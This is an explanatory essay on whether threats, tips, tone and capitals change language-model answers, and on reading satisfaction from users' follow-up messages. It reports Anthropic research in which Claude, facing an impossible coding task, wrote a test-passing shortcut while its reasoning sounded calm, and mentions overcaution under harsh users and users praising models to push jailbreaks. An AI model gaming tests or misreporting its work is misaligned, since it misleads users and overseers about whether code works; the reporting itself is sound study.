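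The effect of deference also depended on the exact wording. One of the three very deferential prompts cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, while the other two, which an automatic classifier rated as equally polite, did not. If Zhang and Li had used only the first, they would probably have concluded that deference does serious harm. Most of the exam studies used one to three phrases per tone, so some of their effects may come from individual phrases. Zhang and Li's rude prompts also had the common flaw of mixing tone with instructions about the answer, since one said "Don't waste my time with explanations."

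Tone may matter more for open-ended answers, but the evidence is harder to interpret. For *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues collected 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish and scored each on eight qualities, including depth, clarity, toxicity and conciseness. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, but the best style depended on the language: courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. A cold reply can lower this score even if all its facts are right, so the score isn't comparable with the share of exam questions a model gets right.

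*Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) tested programming prompts in rude, polite, threatening, sarcastic and neutral tones on models including Claude Opus 4.6. Neutral prompts had the highest average score for correct code, at 5.88 out of 10. Sarcasm lowered that score by 9%, about half a point, and increased sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) by 82.5%. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026), joyful and encouraging prompts led to more accurate answers but also more sycophantic ones. Users who judge an answer by how agreeable it sounds could therefore easily misjudge how a change of tone affected its accuracy.

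Most of these experiments put the rudeness in a single opening prompt, whereas real users often become hostile later. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports insults and threats in 0.84% of users' first messages and 1.25% of their twelfth. By then, the model's input contains the whole conversation, including its own failed answers. Mehta and colleagues came closer to this situation by giving models a polite, impolite or neutral history before the prompt, but an impolite history doesn't necessarily include failed answers.

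A message late in a conversation can also differ in how well it describes the problem. *UserSWE* (2026) tested coding agents with simulated users. In one comparison, three of the four agents solved more tasks and finished sooner when the user was always clear and right about the cause of the problem. Only 19% of the 13,530 real sessions in the study began with such a user. The experiment didn't vary rudeness, but it suggests that the reminder of the 80-word limit improved the tenant's email more than the insult did.

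## Do threats, tips and capital letters work, and why do they seem to?

In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin claimed on the *All-In* podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", Search Engine Journal reports. He meant threats of "physical violence" and gave kidnapping as an example, according to Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much*. The experiments on tone give this claim little support, since threats changed scores by less than two points once models could reason step by step. Many people still believe they have seen a threat, a tip or capital letters work, and they may well have seen a better answer follow one, because that often happens even when the tactic does nothing.

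### The Wharton test

Three months after Brin's remark, the Wharton School report *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested threats and rewards on five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. The tests used 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times with each of nine prompts.

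One of the nine prompts was the plain question. Three others threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR if it answered wrong. Two offered a tip, of either $1,000 or a trillion dollars, and one said "This is very important to my career!" Of the two longer prompts, one was a fake email saying that the model would be shut down unless it got the question right in all 100 trials. The other told the model that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn a billion dollars for a good job.

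Comparing eight phrases with the plain prompt in five models gives 40 comparisons per benchmark. Five differences were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, whereas chance alone would produce about two on each. But 14 of these 15 differences came from the two Gemini models, and most were small. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none. The fake email sharply lowered the Gemini models' engineering scores because the models responded to the email instead of the question.

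Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the most, by close to ten points on the engineering questions after the cancer story. No other model improved much with that story. The story also included the line that the model's predecessor "was killed for not validating their work", which is a hint to check the answer. That hint may have helped more than the money or the mother's illness.

Accuracy changed far more on individual questions than on average. A model's accuracy on a question rose by as much as 36 percentage points with some phrases and fell by as much as 35 with others. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict on which questions a phrase would help.

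Some of these swings were probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time with or without the phrase, two sets of 25 attempts will still differ by at least nine correct answers, or 36 percentage points, in about one of every 65 comparisons. The science questions allow 7,920 such comparisons (198 questions, eight phrases and five models). Models got many of the questions right much more or less than half the time, which makes big swings rarer, but chance should still produce a few of this size. A researcher could find out which swings are real by rerunning the questions where a threat seemed to help and checking whether it helps again.

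### Trying 11 phrases and keeping the best

The sentence about the user's career had already appeared in a 2023 experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added it and ten other phrases, many of them encouraging, to the end of prompts. They called the method EmotionPrompt and reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another, called BIG-Bench. The average scores of the six models, which included GPT-4, show much smaller gains:

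| Tasks | No phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions, no examples given | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Simple instructions, five examples given | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench (0 = guessing, 100 = human expert) | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

When prompts included no examples, a typical emotional phrase raised the average score by only a third of a point, and GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to 78.96. Gains of around 8% appear only in the results for the best phrase. Only one BIG-Bench average more than doubled, as a 115% gain would require, and it was for prompts written by an automatic tool. A typical phrase raised that average from 2.39 to 5.20, about half the score of human-written prompts with no emotional phrase.

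Choosing the best phrase after seeing the scores exaggerates the benefit. Suppose all 11 phrases work equally well, with a true score of $\mu$, and each measured score contains an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the 11 will then be, on average,

$$\mu + 1.59\,\sigma$$

With errors of two points, the best phrase would look 3.2 points better than the average one, which is about the gap in the table for tasks without examples. A user who tries several phrases and keeps whichever seemed to work makes the same mistake with far less data.

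The phrases may do more for open-ended writing. In a separate part of the study, 106 people judged GPT-4's answers to tasks such as writing poems and summaries, and rated them 10.9% higher on average when the prompt included an emotional phrase.

A more recent experiment covers anger, which is closer to what people express after a bad answer. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six emotions on six benchmarks by putting a short emotional sentence before each question, such as "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" On school maths problems, an angry sentence lowered four models' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On medical exam questions, it made little difference whether the user was "angry", "very angry" or "extremely angry". Effects varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

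Rewording the maths problems did more harm than adding emotion to them. Accuracy was 1.6 to 2.5 points lower than on the original problems when the researchers paraphrased them and added anger, and 6.6 to 7.8 points lower when they paraphrased them and added surprise. The paraphrases for surprise may have been worse, since a paraphrase can obscure a detail that the answer depends on. When users vent and rephrase in the same message, the rephrasing may well matter more.

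Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network, EmotionRL, to pick an emotion for each question. It did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks, and they conclude that different questions benefit from different emotions. But a network that only learned which emotions to avoid would also beat that average, so the result is weak evidence that anyone could predict when an angry prompt will help.

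### When "better" means longer

The largest improvements reported for threats don't measure accuracy. Samancioglu (2025), in *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models*, collected 3,390 answers from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on ten kinds of task and reported improvements of up to 1,336%. Most of the "threats" described what was at stake. Some mentioned serious consequences, people who might come to harm, an urgent deadline or senior leaders who required the analysis, and others told the model that it was an expert whose reputation depended on the answer. None of the threats resembled Brin's threats of violence.

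Samancioglu scored the answers on 11 measures, including length, number of sentences, variety of vocabulary and use of formal language, but none of them measures whether an answer is correct. The 1,336% increase was in formal language in Claude's policy analyses after the prompt about its reputation. Increases this large can come from tiny starting values, since going from one formal expression per 1,000 words to 14 is an increase of 1,300%. The same prompt reduced the certainty of Claude's wording by 78%, which Samancioglu counts as a weakness, although admitting doubt may make a policy analysis better.

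The paper's programming example shows the problem with using length as a measure of quality. Asked for a Python function that sorts a list of whole numbers, the model wrote 89 characters. When the prompt added that the code would run in "production systems where failure could have serious consequences", it wrote 1,247. The reported improvement is

$$\frac{1{,}247 - 89}{89} \approx 1{,}300\%$$

Both versions use Python's built-in sorting function, so they sort a valid list identically. The longer one adds checks and documentation, which might be useful in a critical system. It also adds a mistake, because the function is documented as returning an empty list if there is an error, but it stops and reports the error instead. The prompt for the longer version also included new information about the job, so the extra code was a response to a different request, which a calm user could have made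 too.

None of the 11 measures is designed to catch invented facts either. One of the paper's examples is a financial analysis that grew more than fivefold under a deadline and included a revenue of $47.2 million and many other figures. If the model had made them up, the answer would have been just as long and formal. The tenant's 140-word email would also score higher on length than the 76-word one.

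Encouragement can still be useful when a user wants a more elaborate result. In 2025, Anthropic recommended adding "Don't hold back. Give it your all." to get more complex and detailed web designs from Claude 4 models. It also suggested asking for "as many relevant features and interactions as possible", which describes the desired result more directly.

### Capital letters

Most advice on capitals comes from the companies that make the models and is meant for developers, who write standing instructions that a model receives with every request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* says that capitals, bribes and tips are generally unnecessary and that developers should start without them. It warns that GPT-4.1 may give too much weight to such emphasis in prompts written for older models.

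OpenAI doesn't always follow this advice. The prompt behind GPT-4.1's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, includes the line "THE PROBLEM CAN DEFINITELY BE SOLVED WITHOUT THE INTERNET". OpenAI also reports that three reminders, one of which begins "You MUST plan extensively", raised the model's score on this test by close to 20%. But the whole gain could come from the instructions in those reminders, which were to keep going until the problem was solved, to look things up instead of guessing, and to plan.

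Emphasis can also make a model follow an instruction too often. Developers used to write lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because earlier models didn't use their tools, such as web search, often enough. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions, so such lines may make them use a tool when they don't need it, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. The company suggests writing "Use this tool when..." instead.

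A developer who notices only the missed cases will think the capitals worked. Suppose that 20% of requests need a web search. With a calm instruction, the model searches in 90% of the cases that need it and 5% of those that don't. With capitals, these figures rise to 98% and 25%. Missed searches almost disappear, but the share of requests that the model handles correctly falls from 94% to about 80%. (These numbers are invented.)

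Anthropic also recommends giving a reason for a rule. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce ellipses. The advice is sensible, but the example is little evidence about capitals, because the new version also adds information.

Many emphatic instructions are probably left over from older models, like the magic words that Midjourney users stopped needing after an upgrade. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding assistant for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The old instructions included strict rules about code comments, which earlier models needed but which were wrong for some users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly advises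 developers not to carry over every instruction from older prompts.

These guides draw on the companies' experience, but they don't isolate the effect of capitals. A controlled test would give a model the same instruction in ordinary letters and in capitals, then count how often the model follows it when it should and when it shouldn't.

### Can pressure encourage shortcuts?

Pressure might also seem to work because the model cheats. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes evidence from inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had the model write stories whose characters felt one of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories to find a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They could measure how strongly a pattern appeared during other tasks and artificially strengthen or weaken it (*steering*). The patterns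 affect what the model writes, but they don't show that it feels anything.

The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with requirements it could meet only by cheating. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered exploiting a mathematical property that all the test lists shared. It then wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on lists in general. Across similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. In some cases, the model's reasoning sounded calm and methodical even as it cheated, so a user couldn't have spotted the cheating from the tone.

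If a user typed "make the tests pass or I'm cancelling" and the tests then passed, the threat would seem to have worked, even if the code was useless. But the experiment doesn't show that threats cause cheating, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly instead of testing angry messages.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a user's anger simply carries over to the model. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's, including one that described the model's last response as "completely unhelpful". The model's emotion patterns at the end of each message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those just before its reply. When a user was critical, the reply tended to begin with the pattern for calm. Repeated failure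 at an impossible task may therefore be a more likely trigger for cheating than an insult.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, said in an interview that Claude becomes overcautious when users are harsh, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'*. This is an informed impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, it is a reason to expect worse answers from threats.

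### Why a useless tactic seems to work

People usually shout after a failure, and a second attempt often succeeds whatever they type. Suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions. Half are easy, and the model gets them right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 30% of the time. After every wrong answer the user shouts, which has no effect at all:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
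|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on the first try | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Right after shouting | 45 | 105 | 150 |

So 40% of first tries fail, and 37.5% of those failures turn into successes after the user shouts. In general, if $p$ is the model's chance of getting a question right and $E$ is the average over all questions, a retry after a failure succeeds with probability

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.4} = 0.375$$

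That gives users 150 chances per 1,000 questions to credit the shouting, although a calm retry would have succeeded just as often.

The same shouting can also look harmful even though it has no effect, as swearing could in Searchable's data. If users retry calmly first and shout only when that fails too, 245 of the remaining 250 questions are hard, so the model gets about 31% right after the shouting, compared with 37.5% on the calm retry.

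The example assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, which is roughly true if the user opens a new chat each time. In the same chat, the model's input includes its failed answer. The model may repeat the mistake, or the complaint may lead it to try something different, so the real figure could be lower or higher than 37.5%.

Angry messages often name the error as well, as the tenant's did. Suppose naming the error raises the model's success rate on hard questions from 30% to 50% and leaves it at 90% on easy ones. Shouting the correction then fixes 45 easy questions and 175 hard ones, or 55% of the 400 failures. Retrying alone would fix 37.5%, and the information adds the other 17.5 percentage points, but a user who always shouts the correction could easily credit the shouting with the full 55%.

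Repeating an instruction can help. OpenAI says that GPT-4.1 tends to follow the instruction nearer the end of the prompt when two conflict, and Anthropic says that earlier Claude models sometimes needed instructions repeated. The tenant's outburst put the word limit at the end of the conversation, where it may have carried more weight, but a polite reminder would have put it there too.

### An experiment on second attempts

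To separate luck, information and tone, researchers would need to start from real failures. They could save each conversation at the point where the model has just given a bad answer, then continue it in five ways. After the 140-word email, these might be:

- **New draft:** no new message, and the model answers the original request again
- **Calm:** "Try again."
- **Calm, with information:** "That was 140 words and the limit was 80. Try again."
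- **Hostile:** "Try again, you useless idiot."
- **Hostile, with information:** "That was 140 words and the limit was 80. Try again, you useless idiot."

Let $S$ be the share of failures that each version fixes. The success of a hostile correction then splits into four parts:

$$S_{\text{hostile, info}} = \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{[S_{\text{calm}} - S_{\text{new}}]}_{\text{being told to retry}} + \underbrace{[S_{\text{calm, info}} - S_{\text{calm}}]}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{[S_{\text{hostile, info}} - S_{\text{calm, info}}]}_{\text{tone}}$$

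In the invented example, these would be 37.5, 0, 17.5 and 0 percentage points. Comparing the two versions without information would show whether tone matters more when that information is missing. Further versions could test capitals, threats and tips, each in several wordings so that one odd phrase doesn't decide the result.

The researchers should grade the answers without knowing which message came before them. For code, they should use tests that the model can't see, because otherwise a shortcut could count as a success. They should also record refusals separately from wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues used only single prompts and say that emotional wording might have larger effects in longer conversations, so this experiment could find effects that theirs missed.

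If a calm retry fixes 37.5% of failures, an experiment would need about 1,500 failures for each version of the retry prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect of tone, and about 9,200 to detect a two-point effect. Testing every version on the same failures would reduce these numbers somewhat, but they would still be far more than any one user could collect.

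## Can a user's next message show whether the answer was good?

Grading every answer is slow and expensive, so companies often judge an answer by what the user types next. An answer is more likely to be bad if the user complains about it, but software misreads many complaints, and many dissatisfied users never complain.

### Five kinds of reaction

After their Midjourney study, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, turned to chatbots and divided users' reactions into five categories. One of them read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 reactions:

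| Reaction | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "In plain English, 80 words at most" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives a correction | "THE LIMIT WAS 80 WORDS" | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thanks" | 9 |

In the boiler conversation, the tenant's request for 80 words counts as a rephrasing and the "thanks" as praise. The outburst counts as an error with a correction because it repeats the word limit, while "you useless idiot" alone would only point out an error. The tenant's opening message can't be a reaction because no answer came before it. A request for clarification counts as mildly negative, on the assumption that the answer should have included the missing information.

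The last answer in every conversation gets no label, because no message follows it. Conversations in Karnam and colleagues' WildChat sample averaged 2.6 exchanges, so about 38% of answers there get no label.

Users also let many errors pass in the middle of a conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, which contained 48 errors but only 11 negative reactions. Reactions were more than twice as frequent in the newer LMSYS log, perhaps because people now expect more and write to chatbots more naturally.

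### Can software recognize them?

Even people don't always agree on the category. Liu and colleagues had two researchers label the same 54 or so conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the two researchers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Their kappa was 0.74 when they sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither, 0.70 when they decided only whether a message contained feedback, and 0.60 when they used all five categories plus "no feedback".

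Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that most of these messages contained feedback. In LMSYS, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages did, as did 85 of the 86 from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare in both datasets.

These shares are probably too high for the logs as a whole. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and just 34 conversations came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues found a clear verdict in only 18% of WildChat's follow-up messages. Late messages are also a skewed sample because users who got what they wanted tend to stop writing.

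Software does much worse than a second human reader. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, to look for the 101 reactions. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. Its *precision*, the share of flagged passages that were correct, was 43%, and its *recall*, the share of the 101 reactions it found, was a little under 60%. Some of the mistakes are debatable. After a model explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral marked this as a request for clarification, while the human reader had treated it as a new question.

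Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini examples of each category and had it label users' messages. In full conversations, it was correct 55.4% of the time when choosing among praise, complaint and neither, and 49.0% of the time when choosing among all six labels. Only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints, and it found 58% of the real ones. For praise, the corresponding figures were 26% and 32%.

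The reported scores are not fully consistent. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 41.6% at deciding whether a message contained feedback, lower than when it also had to tell praise from complaints. Merging praise and complaints into one "feedback" label can only turn wrong answers into right ones, so its accuracy should have risen. The scores can't all come from the same set of labels, so they are only a rough guide.

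A high accuracy figure can also mislead. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that GPT-4 recognized signs of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, but with precision and recall of only about 73%. By those figures, about 15% of the messages contained such signs, so a program that always answered "no sign of satisfaction" would have been about 85% accurate without detecting any.

### What labelling errors do to a satisfaction score

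Suppose a company tracks the share of answers that draw a complaint. Let $\pi$ be the true share, $s$ the probability that the software flags a real complaint, and $f$ the probability that it flags an ordinary message by mistake. The share it reports is

$$q = s\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

If $s$ is 60%, $f$ is 10% and the true share is 20%, the company measures exactly 20%, because missed complaints and false alarms happen to cancel out. But 40% of the messages it counted as complaints aren't complaints.

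Now suppose a new version of the model halves complaints to 10%. The reported share falls only to 15%, so the company measures only half of the true improvement. As long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same, the measured change is the true change multiplied by $s - f$, which here is 0.5. The company would still see that the new version was better.

The errors are more misleading if their rate changes with the model. If the new version asks more questions, users will answer with extra details, and the software may mistake these for corrections. If that raises $f$ from 10% to 16%, the reported share becomes 20.4%, and the company would conclude that complaints had risen slightly when they had halved. To avoid this mistake, it would have to remeasure the software's accuracy on a hand-checked sample after every release.

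### What the user thought

An outside reader can only judge whether a message looks like a complaint. To learn whether the user was dissatisfied, *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) reused ChatGPT conversations collected by Kim and colleagues, in which users had marked the bad answers themselves. Of the 824 user messages in the English part, 147 (17.8%) came directly after a marked answer.

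Saito and colleagues tested whether programs could pick out those 147. Each program ranked the messages from most to least suspicious, and its score is roughly the share of correct picks, averaged while moving down the list. A random ranking would score 17.8% and a perfect one 100%. The best programs that read the user's message scored about 33%.

GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's message and 20% when given only the model's answer, which suggests that the message contained information GPT-5.1 couldn't get from the answer. But a small language model trained on these conversations scored 32% from the answer alone, almost as high as it did with the message. Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised the trained models' scores.

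Some of the dissatisfied messages show why the task is hard. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote "SHORTER". The user had typed the original request in capitals too, so the capitals don't necessarily show anger. Another user, who was collecting unusual uses for a brick, wrote "10 more" and then "5 more". The user had marked the list before "5 more" as a bad answer, though nothing in that message suggests a complaint.

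Users also correct a model without marking its answer as bad. In a small set of Japanese conversations that Saito and colleagues collected, a user told the model that it had the wrong television programme but hadn't marked the answer as bad. Under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories, that message would count as an error with a correction. The user may have expected to need a second try.

A user's next message reveals much more about whether the answer was good when users have to comment on bad answers. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a program given only the conversation and the chatbot's reply predicted users' satisfaction with about 75% accuracy. Adding the next message raised this to about 95%, but those users had been required to write feedback whenever a reply was bad. On a public demonstration site without that rule, adding the next message raised a similar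 score only from 65 to 71. Part of the difference is because the program wasn't trained on conversations from that site, but much of the rest is probably because users leave out feedback when they don't have to give it.

### Why praise can mislead

Praise is rare, and Liu and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about relying on it. They took 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each log, and scored them with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

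The researchers read the conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many users were trying to *jailbreak* the model, which means getting it to ignore its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further. Their praise was therefore only partly a judgment of the last answer.

The link between praise and prompt quality differs between chat logs. On an automatic measure that gives higher scores for features such as specificity and complexity, prompts that led to praise in LMSYS scored 0.18, against 0.31 for random prompts. In WildChat, they scored slightly higher than random prompts (0.33 against 0.31), mainly because many of them called for creativity, though they were less specific and less likely to call for technical accuracy. Praise in WildChat may therefore reflect what people like to be helped with as well as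 how good the help was.

Refusals explain little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were about as common before ordinary messages as before complaints.

### How companies use the signal

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the sentiment of each message after the first, and labeled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive.

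The software at first classified pasted error messages as anger because they are full of words like "failed" and "fatal". Nam and colleagues fixed this by using a model to separate the pasted text from what the developer had written, then rating only the developer's words.

Two of the researchers checked 50 turns from each category. They agreed with 85% of the negative labels, 69% of the positive ones and 75% of the neutral ones. Errors in the neutral labels matter most because those labels covered 75% of all turns. If a quarter of them were wrong, the software missed praise or complaints in about 19% of all turns, more than twice the 8% in which it found any. A sample of 50 is small, but the method works better for finding examples of problems than for counting them.

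Developers with more negative messages in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back.

OpenAI has applied a similar idea to the public. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had software classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. It labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown based on the user's follow-up message, as Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains. By mid-2025, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Other studies of follow-up messages have found far more complaints than praise:

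| Log | Positive : negative |
|---|---|
| WildChat (Peng and colleagues) | 1 : 17 |
| LMSYS (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 1 : 15 |
| Google's coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | 1 : 7 |
| ChatGPT (Chatterji and colleagues) | more than 4 : 1 |

A difference this large probably comes mostly from what counts as positive, though ChatGPT's users may also have been happier. Suppose that of 100 follow-up messages, 16 complain, four say thanks and 80 carry on without doing either. Counting only explicit praise gives one positive message for every four negative ones. If a classifier also labels 60 of the 80 other messages as satisfied, there are four positive messages for every negative one. *WildFeedback* lists several signs of satisfaction that contain no praise, such as following the model's suggestion, showing curiosity or joking with it.

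People also find it hard to judge whether a user was satisfied. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that when human readers rated the quality of exchanges in 149 WildChat conversations to check OpenAI's classifier, they agreed with each other barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.13). Liu and colleagues' much higher kappas are for the easier question of whether the text contains feedback.

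Averages over many conversations can still be informative when single labels are unreliable. According to a passage from the study quoted in National Review, messages that asked for information or advice scored higher than others both with the classifier and in users' direct ratings. This agreement is reassuring, but both measures would miss bad advice that users didn't recognize as bad.

The average can also rise because the mix of topics changes, even if the model hasn't improved. eDiscovery Today gives a ratio of seven good exchanges to one bad for conversations about self-expression, and about two to one for technical help. If the rated exchanges were split evenly between the two, the overall ratio would be 3.4 to one. If technical help fell to a fifth of them, the ratio would rise to five to one with no change in the quality of the answers. Technical questions did become less common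 in ChatGPT over this period, as Karnam and colleagues' donated histories show for programming.

An A/B test avoids this problem by assigning users to versions at random. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% in a test of a new version of its Composer model. The rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code also rose by 2.28%. This second measure is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how users express themselves.

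### Swearing as a warning sign

Anthropic's Claude Code uses a much simpler signal, the list of swear words and angry phrases revealed in the March 2026 leak. According to Futurism's *Rage Counter*, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, confirmed that the list is one of the signals the team uses to find out "if people are having a good experience". The results appear on an internal dashboard.

The list includes insults, so it would probably catch the tenant's outburst. It would miss the polite request for 80 words, although the four-paragraph email was the worse failure. It would also miss a user who leaves without replying.

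A list of swear words would probably have missed nearly all the negative turns in Nam and colleagues' data. About 7% of turns were negative, but only 0.2% were extremely negative, and profanity was rare even among those. If all the swearing was in the extremely negative turns, the list would have found at most 3% of the negative turns. The share could be higher elsewhere, because Google's developers were using their employer's tool and may have watched their language.

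The rate of swearing also depends on who is typing. Suppose 5% of users swear in 10% of their messages, and everyone else swears in 0.2% of theirs. The overall rate is 0.69%. If the first group grows to 8% of users, the overall rate rises to 0.98%, an increase of more than 40%, with no change in the quality of the answers. Nam and colleagues don't recommend using sentiment as a measure on its own, because personality and stress, among other things, affect it.

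Comparing the same people before and after a release, or assigning them to versions at random, removes most of the effect of personality on how often people swear. In such a comparison, a sudden jump in swearing is a good reason to look for a new fault. A steady rate is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a fault that makes people reword their prompts or leave wouldn't change how often they swear.

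### What a complaint can tell a company that a model can't

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that a company would lose information if it responded to these errors by ignoring users' reactions and having a strong model grade the answers. They took 500 difficult prompts with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer, in four different ways. In one example, a command for deleting inactive accounts is changed to delete every account.

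Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a simulated user's comment that explained how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public logs. In the cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, they asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better:

| Answers and model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version |
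|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For Qwen3-8B with planted errors, another passage gives 43% and 78%.) Feedback helped in every row. Even when the comment said only that the answer was wrong, the share of planted errors fixed rose by 3 to 10 points. But the judge often failed to recognize the better answer. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that scored 34% may have chosen the wrong answer less than 66% of the time.

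The likely reason is that a model that can't detect an error can't fix it or recognize when another answer has fixed it. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B, it was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix without feedback, but only 72% of the time about errors it had needed feedback to fix. Revisions written without feedback also tended to change style more than content, and the judge seemed to prefer those style changes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this explains why Liu and colleagues, who used a reward model as the judge, saw little benefit from feedback when they compared rewritten answers.

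The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. The researchers knew what was wrong in the answers with planted errors, and a person who checked the verdicts on which answers were fixed largely agreed with them (kappa 0.81). For real complaints, another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed only weakly with a person (kappa 0.24). That model was also given the user's comment, so it may have passed a revision simply for doing what the user asked, even if the original answer was right.

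Many real complaints aren't about errors. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent, and most people who ask for pasta would be happy with it. Gemini 3 Flash judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question. A person who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86% of them.

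In the second message, the tenant objected to the email's length, which was the model's fault, and added a detail they had left out earlier. A program that labels the whole message "negative" would count both the length and the missing detail against the model.

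## How does users' adaptation bias the data, and can the bias be corrected?

A company could label every complaint correctly and still misjudge its model, because adaptation changes which prompts the model gets. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 50% of users who send a plain prompt and 80% of those who send an adapted one. It gets 1,000 requests a week, and over a year its users learn its habits:

| | First week | A year later |
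|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 800 | 300 |
| Adapted prompts | 200 | 700 |
| Satisfied after a plain prompt | 400 | 150 |
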